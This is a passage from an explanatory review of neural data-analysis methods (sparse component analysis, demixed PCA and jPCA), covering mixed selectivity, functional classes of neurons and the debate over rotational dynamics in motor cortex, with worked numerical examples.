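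SCA can separate two processes only if they don't overlap too much. Suppose each lasts 100 milliseconds with a strength of 1, and they overlap for τ milliseconds. Summed over every millisecond, their absolute strengths total 200. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one component represents what the processes have in common and the other represents their difference. The absolute strengths now add up to √2 whenever either process is active, for a total of √2(200 − τ). When τ exceeds about 58.6, this total is less than 200, so SCA returns the rotated components, a common drive and a seesaw, as PCA did for the two-neuron table. Zimnik and colleagues consider this limit acceptable, because an experiment in which two processes nearly always occur together gives little reason to call them separate.

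They applied SCA to five kinds of data:

| Data | Units recorded | What the components followed |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys reaching to eight targets | 124 and 130 | preparation, movement, posture |
| Monkeys pedalling with one arm | 116 and 117 | preparation, steady pedalling, stopping, posture |
| Monkeys pedalling with either arm or both | 738 and 586 | left arm, right arm, a few for both arms together |
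| Male *C. elegans* worms mating | 49 to 54 per worm | behaviours such as turning and copulation |
| Artificial network trained on 15 tasks | 128 | relevant stimulus, decision, timing of the output |

In the reaching task, the monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal, reached, held the new position and then returned. PCA's components again mixed these stages. With eight SCA components, a single stage accounted for more than 60 percent of each component's variance across reach directions. Yet SCA and a version of PCA with the same weighting of time points captured almost the same total variance and predicted held-out neurons and conditions equally well. Fit quality therefore gives no reason to prefer the SCA components.

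Small components can matter. In the pedalling data, each preparatory component accounted for only 1 or 2 percent of the explained variance, so an analyst who kept only the few largest components would have missed them.

### Are the separated components distinct computations?

Zimnik and colleagues compared SCA with an established method that uses the known timing of the task to find separate subspaces for preparation, movement and posture. They tried to reconstruct each component from only one of these subspaces. The average R², the share of variance reproduced, was 0.93 for SCA and 0.79 for weighted PCA. Randomly rotated PCA components scored 0.72, so PCA's axes were about as mixed as arbitrary ones. SCA found the experimenters' division without being given the timing, but this agreement doesn't show that the division is right, because the established method assumes it.

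Smoothness could also produce components confined to one stage. PCA of smooth noise gives slow waves, and a sparsity penalty can turn them into pulses. If time again runs in a circle, rotating a constant, a cosine and a sine with equal sums of squares gives three pulses of the form 1 + 2cos(t − t₀), with peaks a third of the circle apart. The pulses fit the data just as well, but their absolute values add up to 11 percent less, so SCA would select them over the waves. Nothing special happens at the peaks, which could be anywhere on the circle. Running SCA on surrogate data as smooth as the recordings would show how much of the separation in time arises this way.

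As a control, Zimnik and colleagues applied SCA only to the delay before the reach, when preparatory activity is fairly steady, and divided the delay into three parts. The SCA components were not significantly more confined to one part than the weighted PCA components were. So SCA does not always separate activity into distinct time periods, although steady activity has few changes over time for it to separate.

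Components that reappear when the same process recurs are better evidence, because smooth noise would be unlikely to repeat in this way. On the return reach, the posture components returned to baseline, some preparatory components briefly became active again, and the movement components reappeared with their pattern across directions reversed. In the pedalling task, four-cycle and seven-cycle movements used the same components, with a longer middle section for seven cycles.

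During pedalling, components that were active when the left arm moved alone were rarely active when the right arm moved alone, and both sets were active when the arms moved together. Zimnik and colleagues checked this without SCA by using an alignment index, which is 1 if two sets of activity occupy the same subspace. The index was near zero for the two arms, so the separation doesn't depend on the sparsity penalty. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* combines SCA with the same kind of check. In that study, neural activity during a slow sine wave reused the subspaces for slow upward and downward ramps, while activity during a chirp, an oscillation of changing frequency, reused those for sine waves of one to three hertz.

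SCA can also wrongly separate activity whose subspaces overlap. Outward and return reaches had an alignment index of 0.43, so their subspaces overlapped considerably. But when Zimnik and colleagues removed the penalty on non-orthogonal weights and requested too many components, SCA split the two reaches into largely separate sets of components. ICA again split components too finely. With the default penalty, the extra SCA components mostly contained noise, but this penalty partly imposes the orthogonality that PCA requires.

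The artificial network allowed a different check on SCA, because earlier analysis of its dynamics had shown that it reused a small number of computations across tasks. SCA found components consistent with this reuse from the activity alone. A non-linear version of SCA, which is a sparse autoencoder with an added orthogonality penalty, found the same four kinds of component in the one-armed pedalling data as the linear version. It needed 10 components to reach an R² of 0.7 on held-out data, while the linear version needed 40.

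The worm results come closest to linking components to causes. The SCA components that followed turning gave a large weight to PVV, a neuron that earlier experiments had shown to drive turning during mating. This supports the turning components, but worm neurons have more specialised roles than neurons in a monkey's motor cortex. On average, the correlation between a component and the behaviour it followed best was 0.47 for SCA and 0.37 for weighted PCA.

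The monkey data include no comparable perturbation of a single SCA component, and some of the labels are tentative. For example, the stopping components become active about half a second before the pedalling ends, so they could prepare the stop, carry it out or do both. Zimnik and colleagues suggest separating the two by telling the animal where to stop, then giving it an unpredictable signal to do so.

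## Demixed PCA and the experimenter's labels

SCA can separate processes that are active at different times. But in the prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in memory and decisions, signals often overlap in the same neurons at the same time. A single neuron may respond both to what an animal has just seen and to the choice it is about to make, a property called mixed selectivity. Demixed PCA (dPCA) separates such signals using the experimenter's record of the stimulus and the decision on each trial.

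### Mixed selectivity

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, studied prefrontal neurons in monkeys that had to remember sequences of pictures. After eliminating individual neurons' selectivity for one aspect of the task, they could still decode that aspect from the whole population.

This is possible because a neuron with no overall preference can respond to particular combinations of picture and task. Suppose a neuron fires four spikes when picture A appears in task 1 or picture B appears in task 2, and none for the other two combinations. It fires an average of two spikes across the pictures in either task. But if other neurons identify the picture, this neuron's firing shows which task the monkey is doing.

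The neuron in this example has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because its response is not the sum of one response to the picture and another to the task. If all neurons added the two responses, the four conditions would form a parallelogram in state space, and no weighted sum of the neurons could separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The nonlinear neuron lifts one pair out of the plane, so a weighted sum can separate the four conditions into any two groups.

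It is less clear how common nonlinear mixed selectivity is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas. Its origin is also uncertain. Random connections would produce some of the mixing, but *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) found that models with fixed random inputs only partly explained the selectivity in monkey recordings.

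### How demixed PCA works

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the method with a task in which monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart. The monkeys pressed one of two buttons to report which vibration had the higher frequency. The six possible frequencies of the first vibration and the two possible decisions gave 12 conditions.

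The analyst first subtracts each neuron's overall average and then splits its activity into parts:

- Time: the average over all conditions at each moment.
- Stimulus: the average for each stimulus at each moment, minus the time part.
- Decision: the average for each decision at each moment, minus the time part.
- Interaction: whatever remains of the average for each condition.
- Noise: the difference between each trial and the average for its condition.

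The data matrix is the sum of these parts:

X = X(time) + X(stimulus) + X(decision) + X(interaction) + noise

If every condition has the same number of trials, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total variance. If the numbers differ, the analyst can use the condition averages so that each condition counts equally.

The parts alone don't show how to read the stimulus from the population's activity, because computing them requires the labels. dPCA therefore looks for weighted sums of the neurons that reproduce one part as closely as possible. For the stimulus, it minimises

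‖X(stimulus) − XDF‖² + μ‖DF‖²

The decoder matrix D turns the neurons' activity into the strengths of a few components, and the encoder matrix F turns those strengths back into activity. XD and F correspond to A and B in the earlier notation. Unlike PCA, dPCA can use different weights for the two steps. The second term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights that would fit the noise.

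Without the penalty, the error comes from stimulus activity that the components fail to reproduce and from activity in the other parts that leaks into them. A component that captures a lot of variance but mixes stimulus with decision therefore produces a large error.

To find the solution, the analyst uses linear regression to predict X(stimulus) from X and applies PCA to the predictions. The principal directions form the encoder, and combining them with the regression weights gives the decoder. Applying the same procedure separately to the other parts gives the time, decision and interaction components. Unlike most ICA algorithms, this procedure doesn't require a random start.

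### A two-neuron example

Suppose two neurons each fire five spikes on average, and their responses to the stimulus and the decision add together. The table shows their spike counts in four conditions and the strengths of the PCA and dPCA components, calculated after subtracting the average and without rescaling.

| Stimulus | Decision | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | PCA 1 | PCA 2 | dPCA stimulus | dPCA decision |
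|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | yes | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| high | no | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| low | yes | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| low | no | 2 | 2 | −6 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

PCA returns the sum and the difference of the two neurons' activity. The sum accounts for 90 percent of the variance, but both components depend equally on the stimulus and the decision. Neither component alone reveals the stimulus in every condition.

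dPCA averages the two neurons' responses for each stimulus, giving 7 and 6 spikes for high and 3 and 4 for low. Subtracting each neuron's overall mean of 5 spikes leaves a stimulus part of (2, 1) for high and (−2, −1) for low. The decision part, computed the same way, is (1, 2) for yes and (−1, −2) for no, and the interaction part is zero. The stimulus decoder is twice neuron 1 minus neuron 2, which cancels the decision part. The decision decoder is twice neuron 2 minus neuron 1.

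The stimulus decoder gives neuron 2 a negative weight even though neuron 2 fires more for the high stimulus. The negative weight mainly serves to cancel the decision signal in neuron 1. Decoder weights are therefore a poor guide to what a neuron responds to. The encoder weights, (2, 1), show that both neurons respond more to the high stimulus.

Noise makes the separation less complete. If each neuron also has independent noise with a variance of 1, the best stimulus decoder weights the neurons in the ratio 4 to −1 instead of 2 to −1. These weights reduce the noise but leave some of the decision signal in the component, where it accounts for about 8 percent of the variance across conditions. The ridge penalty has a similar effect. If the stimulus and the decision had changed the two neurons in the same proportions, no linear decoder could have separated them.

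### Testing the components on held-out trials

Kobak and colleagues analyzed neurons that were mostly recorded in different sessions, so they built "pseudo-trials" by combining one trial from each neuron in the same condition. To choose the size of the penalty, they held out one pseudo-trial per condition, fitted the components to the remaining trials and measured the error on the held-out ones. They averaged this error over ten such splits. The best penalty gave only slightly lower error than no penalty.

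They then tested whether each component could be used to identify the condition it was supposed to represent. For a stimulus component, they averaged its strength for each stimulus at each moment and assigned each held-out pseudo-trial to the stimulus with the nearest average. They repeated this 100 times with different held-out trials. For comparison, they ran the whole procedure on 100 data sets in which trials had been shuffled between conditions. They counted a component as informative only when its accuracy exceeded all 100 shuffled results for at least a tenth of a second.

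This test guards against components that only fit noise. But shuffling the trials also removes the tuning of individual neurons, so the test can't show whether a component is a byproduct of that tuning. Checking for that requires surrogate data. Pseudo-trials also lose any noise the neurons shared, and in a real trial that noise could make decoding easier or harder.

### Four data sets

| Task | Animals and area | Neurons | What the components followed |
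|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two vibrations | monkeys, prefrontal cortex | 832 | first vibration, decision |
| Compare the positions of two squares | monkeys, prefrontal cortex | 956 | positions, match or non-match |
| Choose a water port by smell | rats, orbitofrontal cortex | 437 | reward, decision, odour |
| Judge mixtures of two odours | rats, orbitofrontal cortex | 214 | similar, plus a signal resembling confidence |

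In all four data sets, dPCA captured almost as much variance as PCA. To measure how well it separated the variables, Kobak and colleagues calculated the largest share of variance in each component that came from a single part. In the vibration task, this share averaged 0.55 for individual neurons, 0.76 for the first 15 PCA components and 0.98 for the first 15 dPCA components. Since dPCA is designed to separate the parts, its high score mainly shows that they were separable in these data.

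Components common to all conditions accounted for 65 to 90 percent of the variance that remained after subtracting an estimate of the noise. These components changed over the trial in the same way regardless of the stimulus or the decision. Kobak and colleagues attribute them partly to overall changes in firing, for example when a stimulus appears. They suggest more tentatively that breathing, body movements or motivation may also vary in step with the task. An analysis of only stimulus and decision signals would miss most of this variance.

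The encoder directions for different variables were mostly close to orthogonal, although dPCA doesn't require this. Of 277 pairs, 38 were significantly non-orthogonal. An earlier version of the method, which required orthogonality, separated the variables less well and missed some weak components.

The components mostly confirmed findings from the original experiments. When a reviewer asked what dPCA added, Kobak and colleagues described it as "first and foremost" a quick way to visualise data and compare experiments. They call the components "building blocks" of neural activity in the sense that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of them, which is close to the weak reading.

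### What the labels leave out

dPCA can sort activity only by the labels the analyst supplies. In the rat experiments, the labels were the odour and the chosen port, but many neurons responded to reward. A rat received a reward only if its choice matched the odour, so the reward signal appeared as an interaction between odour and decision. In the first of the two rat tasks, labelling the trials by odour and reward instead would have made the decision appear as the interaction. The neural activity would have been the same.

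The squares task had a similar problem. The second square appeared in either the same position as the first or the opposite one, so the first position, combined with whether the two matched, determined the second. Kobak and colleagues therefore describe the interaction components as stimulus components "in disguise", which they could recognise because they knew the design of the task.

An unlabelled variable that correlates with a label is harder to detect. Suppose a neuron's firing doesn't depend on an animal's decision, but the neuron fires ten extra spikes whenever the animal leans left. If the animal leans left on 90 percent of the trials in which it chooses left, and on 10 percent of the others, the neuron averages nine extra spikes when the animal chooses left and one when it doesn't. dPCA assigns this difference of eight spikes to the decision, and collecting more trials won't correct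 the error. Kobak and colleagues warn that the rats' decision components may reflect the direction of movement or the animal's position. They analysed only correct trials in the vibration task, so a decision component there could reflect the correct answer rather than the monkey's choice.

Adding labels helps only if there are enough data. Each new label doubles the number of parts, from four with two labels to 32 with five. Every combination of conditions must also occur in the data, which is a problem when an animal rarely makes mistakes. Kobak and colleagues had to leave pure odours out of the fit for the mixture task because the rats made almost no errors on them. They also needed about 100 neurons for satisfactory separation, even with two labels besides time.

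dPCA also has difficulty if the brain uses the same pattern for different variables at different times. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) trained mice to compare two tones separated by a one-second delay, then wait another second before reporting whether they matched. In the medial prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained to read the first tone during the first delay could also read the upcoming choice during the second. Osako and colleagues concluded that the mice reused one subspace for both memories. Because dPCA applies the same decoder at every moment, this overlap would make the stimulus and decision components harder to separate, and an analyst might see only that the separation had failed.

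### Do neurons form functional classes?

dPCA components don't show whether the neurons behind them are specialists. If neuron 1 in the example had responded only to the stimulus and neuron 2 only to the decision, dPCA would have returned components with the same strengths. The difference would appear in the encoder weights. When Kobak and colleagues examined the weights of the first 15 components, they found a single cluster of neurons in each data set. Each component was spread across the population, with no distinct group of stimulus or decision neurons.

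Finding some neurons that respond to only one variable does not prove that they form a distinct class. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes prefrontal neurons that responded only to a number or only to a decision, alongside others with mixed responses. But if neurons combine variables in continuously varying proportions, a few will respond almost entirely to one variable. To show that there are classes, researchers need to find gaps or dense groups in the distribution of responses. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues note in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that it remains unclear how best to design and analyse such tests.

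The broadest test so far found few classes of neurons. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026) analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, all recorded during the same decision task. Neurons were specialised in primary sensory areas, while responses elsewhere were much more diverse, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. A neuron's responses were still a good guide to which part of the cortex it came from. Lorenzo Posani compares this to a map of voters, where neighbourhoods have clear political leanings but individual residents hold mixed opinions.

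This distinction between regions and neurons matters for brain scans. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* reports functionally distinct populations in every region of the human cortex, but it uses fMRI, and each voxel contains a great many neurons. Voxels can differ consistently even if the neurons inside them have mixed responses.

Osako and colleagues did find groups of neurons within regions. They described each neuron by a vector of 16 numbers, its responses in four types of trial during two stimulus periods and two delays. These vectors pointed in more similar directions than vectors drawn from a single Gaussian would. Osako and colleagues then fitted mixtures of Gaussians and chose the number of groups with a criterion that penalises extra ones. The best fit had four groups among 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and three among 241 in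 the posterior parietal cortex. One prefrontal group mainly distinguished the tones while they played, and another held information during the delays.

These tests give good evidence that the responses were not randomly mixed, but weaker evidence that the neurons form separate classes. A mixture of Gaussians can divide a single cloud into several groups if the cloud isn't Gaussian, and neurons can favour certain directions without forming distinct groups. In most groups, neurons also fluctuated together more than they did with neurons outside the group. This supports the grouping, although similarly tuned neurons often share fluctuations anyway. The groups didn't differ in spike shape or location within each area.

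The disagreement with Posani and colleagues may come from the tasks as well as the statistics. Osako's mice had to hold information through two delays, which could lead neurons to specialise in memory. Stefano Fusi, who co-led the work on 43 regions, wants to test whether specialisation depends on the task.

Osako and colleagues tested the groups' causal roles only in artificial networks trained to reproduce the mouse recordings. Silencing one group disrupted stimulus processing, and silencing another disrupted memory. In the mice, they could only silence a whole area at a time, which impaired performance during nearly every stage of the task.

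## Rotations in motor cortex and the dispute over jPCA

Demixed PCA, PCA and SCA do not use the order of time points within a trial. If an analyst reordered the time points in the same way for every condition, each method would return the same components, with their values over time reordered to match. jPCA, a method for finding rotations, does depend on the order because it fits a model of how activity changes from one moment to the next.

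Mark Churchland and John Cunningham designed jPCA to study the motor cortex, which helps control movement. Neuroscientists had long tried to match the activity of its neurons to features of a movement, such as the direction or speed of the hand, but they disagreed about which features mattered. Another possibility was that the motor cortex is a dynamical system, whose activity at one moment largely determines its activity at the next. According to the Simons Foundation (2020), this idea was published as early as 1992 but was hard to test until experimenters could record from populations of neurons.

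### How jPCA works

The analyst starts with each neuron's average firing rate over time in each condition, which here means each type of reach. The procedure is then:

1. Scale the neurons so that the most active ones don't dominate.
2. At each moment, subtract each neuron's average across conditions, which leaves only the activity that differs between reaches.
3. Run PCA and keep the first six components.
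4. Calculate how the six strengths change from each time-step to the next.
5. Find the rotation that best predicts these changes from the strengths themselves.

The last step fits the equation

dx/dt = Mx

where x lists the six strengths at one moment and M is a matrix with six rows and six columns. jPCA requires M to be skew-symmetric, which means that Mᵀ = −M. This leaves 15 numbers to estimate instead of 36, and it allows no motion except rotation. The squared length of x changes at the rate 2xᵀMx. Skew-symmetry makes xᵀMx equal to its own negative, so it must be zero. The state can therefore turn around the origin but can't move towards it or away from it.

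The eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary and come in pairs, ±iω. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which the state rotates at ω radians per second. Six dimensions give three such planes, and researchers usually plot the one with the largest ω. The planes lie within the space spanned by the six PCA components, so they can't contain a pattern that PCA left out. To measure how well rotation describes the data, the analyst divides the R² of the skew-symmetric fit by the R² of a fit with no restriction on M. A ratio near 1 means that rotation fits the data almost as well as the best linear model does.

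Suppose two neurons fluctuate around their averages as x₁ = cos(ωt) and x₂ = sin(ωt). Their rates of change are −ω sin(ωt), which is −ωx₂, and ω cos(ωt), which is ωx₁. The matrix is therefore

```
M = [ 0  -ω ]
    [ ω   0 ]
```

If one neuron follows cos(ωt) and another follows sin(ωt), the matrix relating their activity to its rate of change is skew-symmetric and fits perfectly, and plotting one neuron against the other gives a circle. If both neurons followed cos(ωt), the plot would be a straight line and the best skew-symmetric fit would be zero. A rotation therefore requires the neurons to oscillate out of step with each other.

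This M could describe a circuit in which neuron 1 excites neuron 2 and neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1. But it would fit two unconnected neurons equally well if both received the same oscillating signal from elsewhere and neuron 2 received it a quarter of a cycle later. Much of the dispute about jPCA stems from this ambiguity.

### The reaching experiments

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) analysed nine data sets from four monkeys. Seven came from single-electrode recordings of 469 neurons in total, and the other two came from implanted arrays that recorded 146 and 218 units. The monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached. Each data set covered 27 to 108 types of reach. Two monkeys made only straight reaches, while the other two also reached around barriers. The researchers applied jPCA to 200 milliseconds of activity,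 beginning when preparatory activity gave way to movement activity.

The neural state rotated in the same direction in all conditions, even when the reaches went in opposite directions or curved in opposite ways. The starting point of each rotation followed from the activity during the delay. On average, the first jPCA plane contained 28 percent of the total variance, about as much as the second and third PCA components together (29 percent), so jPCA had not picked out a minor signal. The rotations lasted only 1 to 1.5 cycles, at up to about 2.5 hertz. At 2.5 hertz, a 200-millisecond plot shows half a turn.

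For comparison, Churchland and colleagues simulated neurons tuned to the velocity and speed of the monkeys' actual reaches. jPCA found no robust or consistent rotations in the simulated responses. Adding tuning to position, acceleration and jerk made the responses rise and fall several times, but jPCA still found no consistent rotations. It found none in recordings from the monkeys' arm muscles either, although muscle activity also rises and falls several times during a reach.

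They concluded that the motor cortex generates movement through its own dynamics. Preparation sets the starting state, and the rotation that follows supplies waves from which the brain can build commands to the muscles. To show that this was feasible, they fitted the activity of a shoulder muscle with two waves, which in one data set had frequencies of 2.8 and 0.3 hertz. The frequencies were the same for every reach, but the two amplitudes, two phases and a constant offset could vary. The correlation with the real muscle activity was between 0.97 and 0.99, but because the model had five adjustable numbers for each reach, this shows only that the scheme could work.

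Comparing fast and slow reaches was a harder test. If neurons represent velocity, their activity should unfold faster during faster reaches, whereas the two-wave model has fixed frequencies. In the two monkeys that made both fast and slow reaches, the rotations were larger for fast reaches but slightly slower, at 8.8 radians per second versus 9.8 in one monkey and 12.2 versus 13.5 in the other.

### A fixed order of firing

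Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, looked for a simpler explanation in one of the same data sets, which had 218 units and 108 conditions. When they averaged each neuron's response across conditions and sorted the neurons by when this average peaked, the responses looked like a wave passing through the population. Sorting can make even random responses look like a wave, so it matters that roughly the same order held in the individual conditions.

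They then divided the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the groups' average activity against each other. This produced curved loops without jPCA. Shuffling the conditions separately for each neuron hardly changed the loops, so they did not depend on how different neurons responded to the same reach.

To see whether a fixed firing order was enough to produce circles, Lebedev and colleagues simulated 218 neurons with no motor properties. Each neuron fired a single burst one millisecond after the neuron before it, and the size of the burst varied at random between conditions. With its default settings, jPCA returned noise. It returned circles only when the sequence began 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions. Likewise, it found circles in the shuffled recordings only with a delay of 100 milliseconds in half of the conditions. When all the simulated neurons fired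 at once, jPCA found no circles, even with different onsets.

The noise came from subtracting the average across conditions, and with that step turned off, the simulated sequence gave circles without any delays. The two-neuron example shows why. If every condition is identical, subtracting the average leaves nothing. Now suppose that half of the conditions run ahead by an angle φ and the other half lag by φ. The average is the original pair of waves multiplied by cos φ, and subtracting it from the early conditions leaves

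(−sin φ sin ωt, sin φ cos ωt)

This traces a circle of radius sin φ in the original direction. The late conditions trace the same circle, starting from the opposite side.

Random burst sizes don't have this effect. They leave (d₁ cos ωt, d₂ sin ωt), where d₁ and d₂ are the deviations of the two neurons' burst sizes from their averages. The state turns one way if d₁ and d₂ have the same sign and the other way if they don't, so the rotations cancel across conditions.

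Default jPCA therefore finds rotations in a fixed order of firing only if the neurons also share some difference between conditions in the timing or size of their responses. Real reaches differ in speed and distance, so shared differences in size are plausible. Delays of 100 or 150 milliseconds are less plausible, because Churchland and colleagues had carefully aligned their data to the start of each movement. The critics also analysed 600 milliseconds of activity instead of 200. Their simulation shows that jPCA can find rotations in a sequence unrelated to movement, but it is weaker evidence that the original rotations arose this way.

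Lebedev and colleagues call the subtraction arbitrary, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose the true law is

dx/dt = Mx + u(t)

where u(t) is an input that is the same in every condition, such as a signal to start moving. Subtracting the average across conditions removes u(t) and leaves dx/dt = Mx for the remainder. This fails if M itself changes between conditions, as it would for a spring that carries different masses, which is the critics' example.

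They also used regression to turn the neural activity into a circle and a figure of eight, and the fits carried over to conditions they had left out. This comparison is less persuasive because they chose each curve in advance and could adjust a weight for every neuron on both axes. Such a fit might work for any population that changes in a consistent way over time, whereas jPCA has to predict the changes in activity from the activity itself.

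Lebedev and colleagues raise a stronger objection, which is that jPCA would find rotations even in neurons pooled from different monkeys, which can't belong to one circuit. Because the method works on activity averaged across trials, it can't show whether a fluctuation in one neuron on a particular trial affects another neuron a moment later.

### The reply and a stricter test

Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, replied that a simple sequence describes real motor neurons poorly, because the activity of many of them rises and falls several times during a reach, or peaks at different times in different reaches. They added that complicated responses don't make rotations inevitable, since muscle activity is also complicated but doesn't show rotations. They also cited Elsayed and Cunningham's finding that simpler features of the data don't fully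 account for the dynamics in motor cortex.

Vyas and colleagues maintain that the rotations produced by sequences differ from the recorded ones, relying on Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*. Michaels and colleagues found that the simulated velocity neurons in the original 2012 comparison all had the same delay between activity and movement, whereas delays in real recordings vary with a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds. When they gave 200 simulated velocity-tuned neurons delays that varied by this much, jPCA found clear rotations. Simulated neurons that only represent velocity can therefore produce rotations too, so the contrast reported in 2012 depended partly on an overly simple null model.

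They then devised a test that shuffles the conditions separately for each neuron. Shuffling alone destroys rotations in both tuned and dynamical models, so the procedure then swaps pairs of conditions within randomly chosen neurons. It keeps each swap that brings the covariances between neurons closer to their original values and stops when they match to 95 percent. The p-value is the share of these shuffled data sets in which rotation fits better than in the original. The table gives the fit ratio and the p-value for four cases.

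| Data | Fit ratio | p |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tuning with varied delays | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Two-wave dynamical model | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Artificial recurrent network | 0.74 | below 0.001 |
| Monkey motor cortex | 0.77 | below 0.001 |

The p-values distinguish velocity tuning from the real recordings, which the ratios alone would not have done. They differ because the rotations in motor cortex depend on how the neurons' responses to the same reach are related, while the rotations in the tuning model don't.

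Lebedev and colleagues object that jPCA may have failed on some of the shuffled data for technical reasons, because the data were unsuitable for it. That can't be the whole explanation, since jPCA still found rotations in the tuning model after the same shuffling. But the test can miss real dynamics. Michaels and colleagues note that a dynamical system would fail it if the rotations had the same phase in every condition. In the motor cortex data, the test generally reached significance only with more than 30 neurons and more than eight conditions.

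The artificial network in the table also shows that tuning and dynamics can coexist. Michaels and colleagues trained it to produce the hand velocities for the reaches. They could predict the direction of a reach from the preferred directions of the network's units, although those directions changed during the movement. Finding neurons tuned to direction is therefore weak evidence against a dynamical account.

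The critics responded in *Rotational dynamics versus sequence-like responses*. They report that many neurons in the recordings do respond with the same timing and shape across reaches, and that the more variable neurons also form sequences, visible in how their variance across conditions changes over time. Both kinds of response contribute to the rotations. They add that they see no contradiction in principle between their results and the dynamical account, a much milder position than they took in 2019.

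Showing that rotations come from a sequence leaves open what produces the sequence, because a recurrent network can generate one. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes artificial recurrent networks that showed strong rotations after being trained on a decision task. The paper calls these rotations a "by-product" of sequential activity, but the networks producing that activity were dynamical systems by design.

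### Travelling waves

Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, showed that a travelling wave, in which each neuron fires the same burst slightly later than the previous neuron, is enough to make the state rotate in a single condition. PCA returns waves from such activity, as it did for the shifted copies of a random vector. Whether many conditions rotate together also depends on how activity varies within and between them.

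Kuzmina and colleagues compared recordings without first reducing them to six components. They multiplied the matrix of changes in activity by the transposed matrix of activity and examined the leading pair of eigenvalues. Large imaginary parts indicate rotation, and large real parts indicate that the state moves towards or away from the origin. Across 59 recordings from five data sets, they found the clearest rotations in motor and premotor cortex during reaching. The shuffled versions of the 2012 data scored lower.

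Kuzmina and colleagues conclude that rotations reveal only a wave of activity and give no insight into the system that generates it, but the evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. All the data sets showed a wave, including those without clear rotations, so a wave alone can't explain why only some had clear rotations. The wave model also fitted the recordings well, but the researchers fitted a separate curve to each neuron in each condition. The good fit therefore shows that individual responses look like single bursts but doesn't show that the bursts form a wave. Kuzmina and colleagues present the model as a description of the data and don't propose it as an account of how the cortex produces movement.

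Their results also show how easily a judgement about rotations can change. In recordings from the somatosensory cortex during grasping, widening the smoothing window from 10 to 20 milliseconds was enough to make rotations appear. Many studies also use few conditions. Eight is the most common number, according to the paper, which is slightly fewer than Michaels and colleagues usually needed for a significant result.

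### Areas and movements without rotations

All of these groups, including the critics, find rotations in the reaching data, so the pattern itself is not in doubt. It is harder to establish what we can learn from the rotations about the motor cortex. We would learn very little if they appeared in every population with complicated responses.

*Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex* (Lara, Cunningham and Churchland, 2018) compared motor cortex with the supplementary motor area, which is involved in starting and sequencing movements. Two monkeys reached in eight directions, and the rules for when to start varied between trials. Individual neurons in the two areas behaved similarly, as did some standard population averages. Activity in both areas also shifted in the same way just before every movement, whatever its direction.

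Instead of jPCA, Lara and colleagues used a method that looks for any linear law of motion. They found strong rotations in motor cortex, at 1.5 to 3 hertz. In the supplementary motor area, rotations were weak and none were at those frequencies, even though single neurons there had considerable activity in the same range. The neurons in this area fired less, so their averages were slightly noisier, but the difference seems too small to explain the result.

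This is good evidence that complicated responses don't automatically produce rotations. But the sequence account also requires a consistent order of firing, so the evidence doesn't refute it. Comparing the order of peak firing in the two areas would test that account more directly. Kuzmina and colleagues also cite reports that the supplementary motor area does show rotations when monkeys turn a hand crank or estimate a time interval.

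Grasping is another exception. Suresh and colleagues reported in 2020 that during grasping, the motor cortex lacked the rotations it shows during reaching. Kuzmina and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because neurons fire in a fixed order when an animal reaches but not when it grasps. Alternatively, sensory signals may drive more of the activity during grasping. But Kuzmina and colleagues found moderate rotation in some grasping recordings, so the contrast may also depend on the recording and how analysts prepare it.

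### Visual and motor cortex compared

Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) looked for dynamics without relying on rotations. In *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles*, they arranged recordings in a three-way table, or tensor, of neurons by conditions by times. They then rebuilt the table in two ways, once from a few "basis-neurons", each with a response at every time in every condition, and once from the same number of "basis-conditions", each with a response from every neuron at every time.

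The reasoning is simplest for linear models. If ten outside signals drive a population, the activity of every neuron is a mixture of those ten signals, and ten basis-neurons are enough. If the population follows its own law of motion,

x(t + 1) = Ax(t)

then the starting state determines everything that follows. When the starting states span ten dimensions, every condition is a mixture of ten basis-conditions. Longer recordings don't change either number.

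Basis-neurons reconstructed a recording from the visual cortex of a monkey watching films 33 percent better than basis-conditions did, but they reconstructed a motor cortex recording 68 percent worse. Basis-neurons were better for all three visual data sets, and basis-conditions were better for all four motor data sets. Two models of motor cortex based on tuning resembled the visual data, while three based on dynamics resembled the real motor cortex data. Neither basis was clearly better for muscle recordings.

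This result argues against the simple tuning models, but not against tuning with varied delays. In the simulation by Michaels and colleagues, the activity of neuron n during a reach in direction θ is a burst with the neuron's own delay, multiplied by

[1 + cos(θ − θₙ)] / 2

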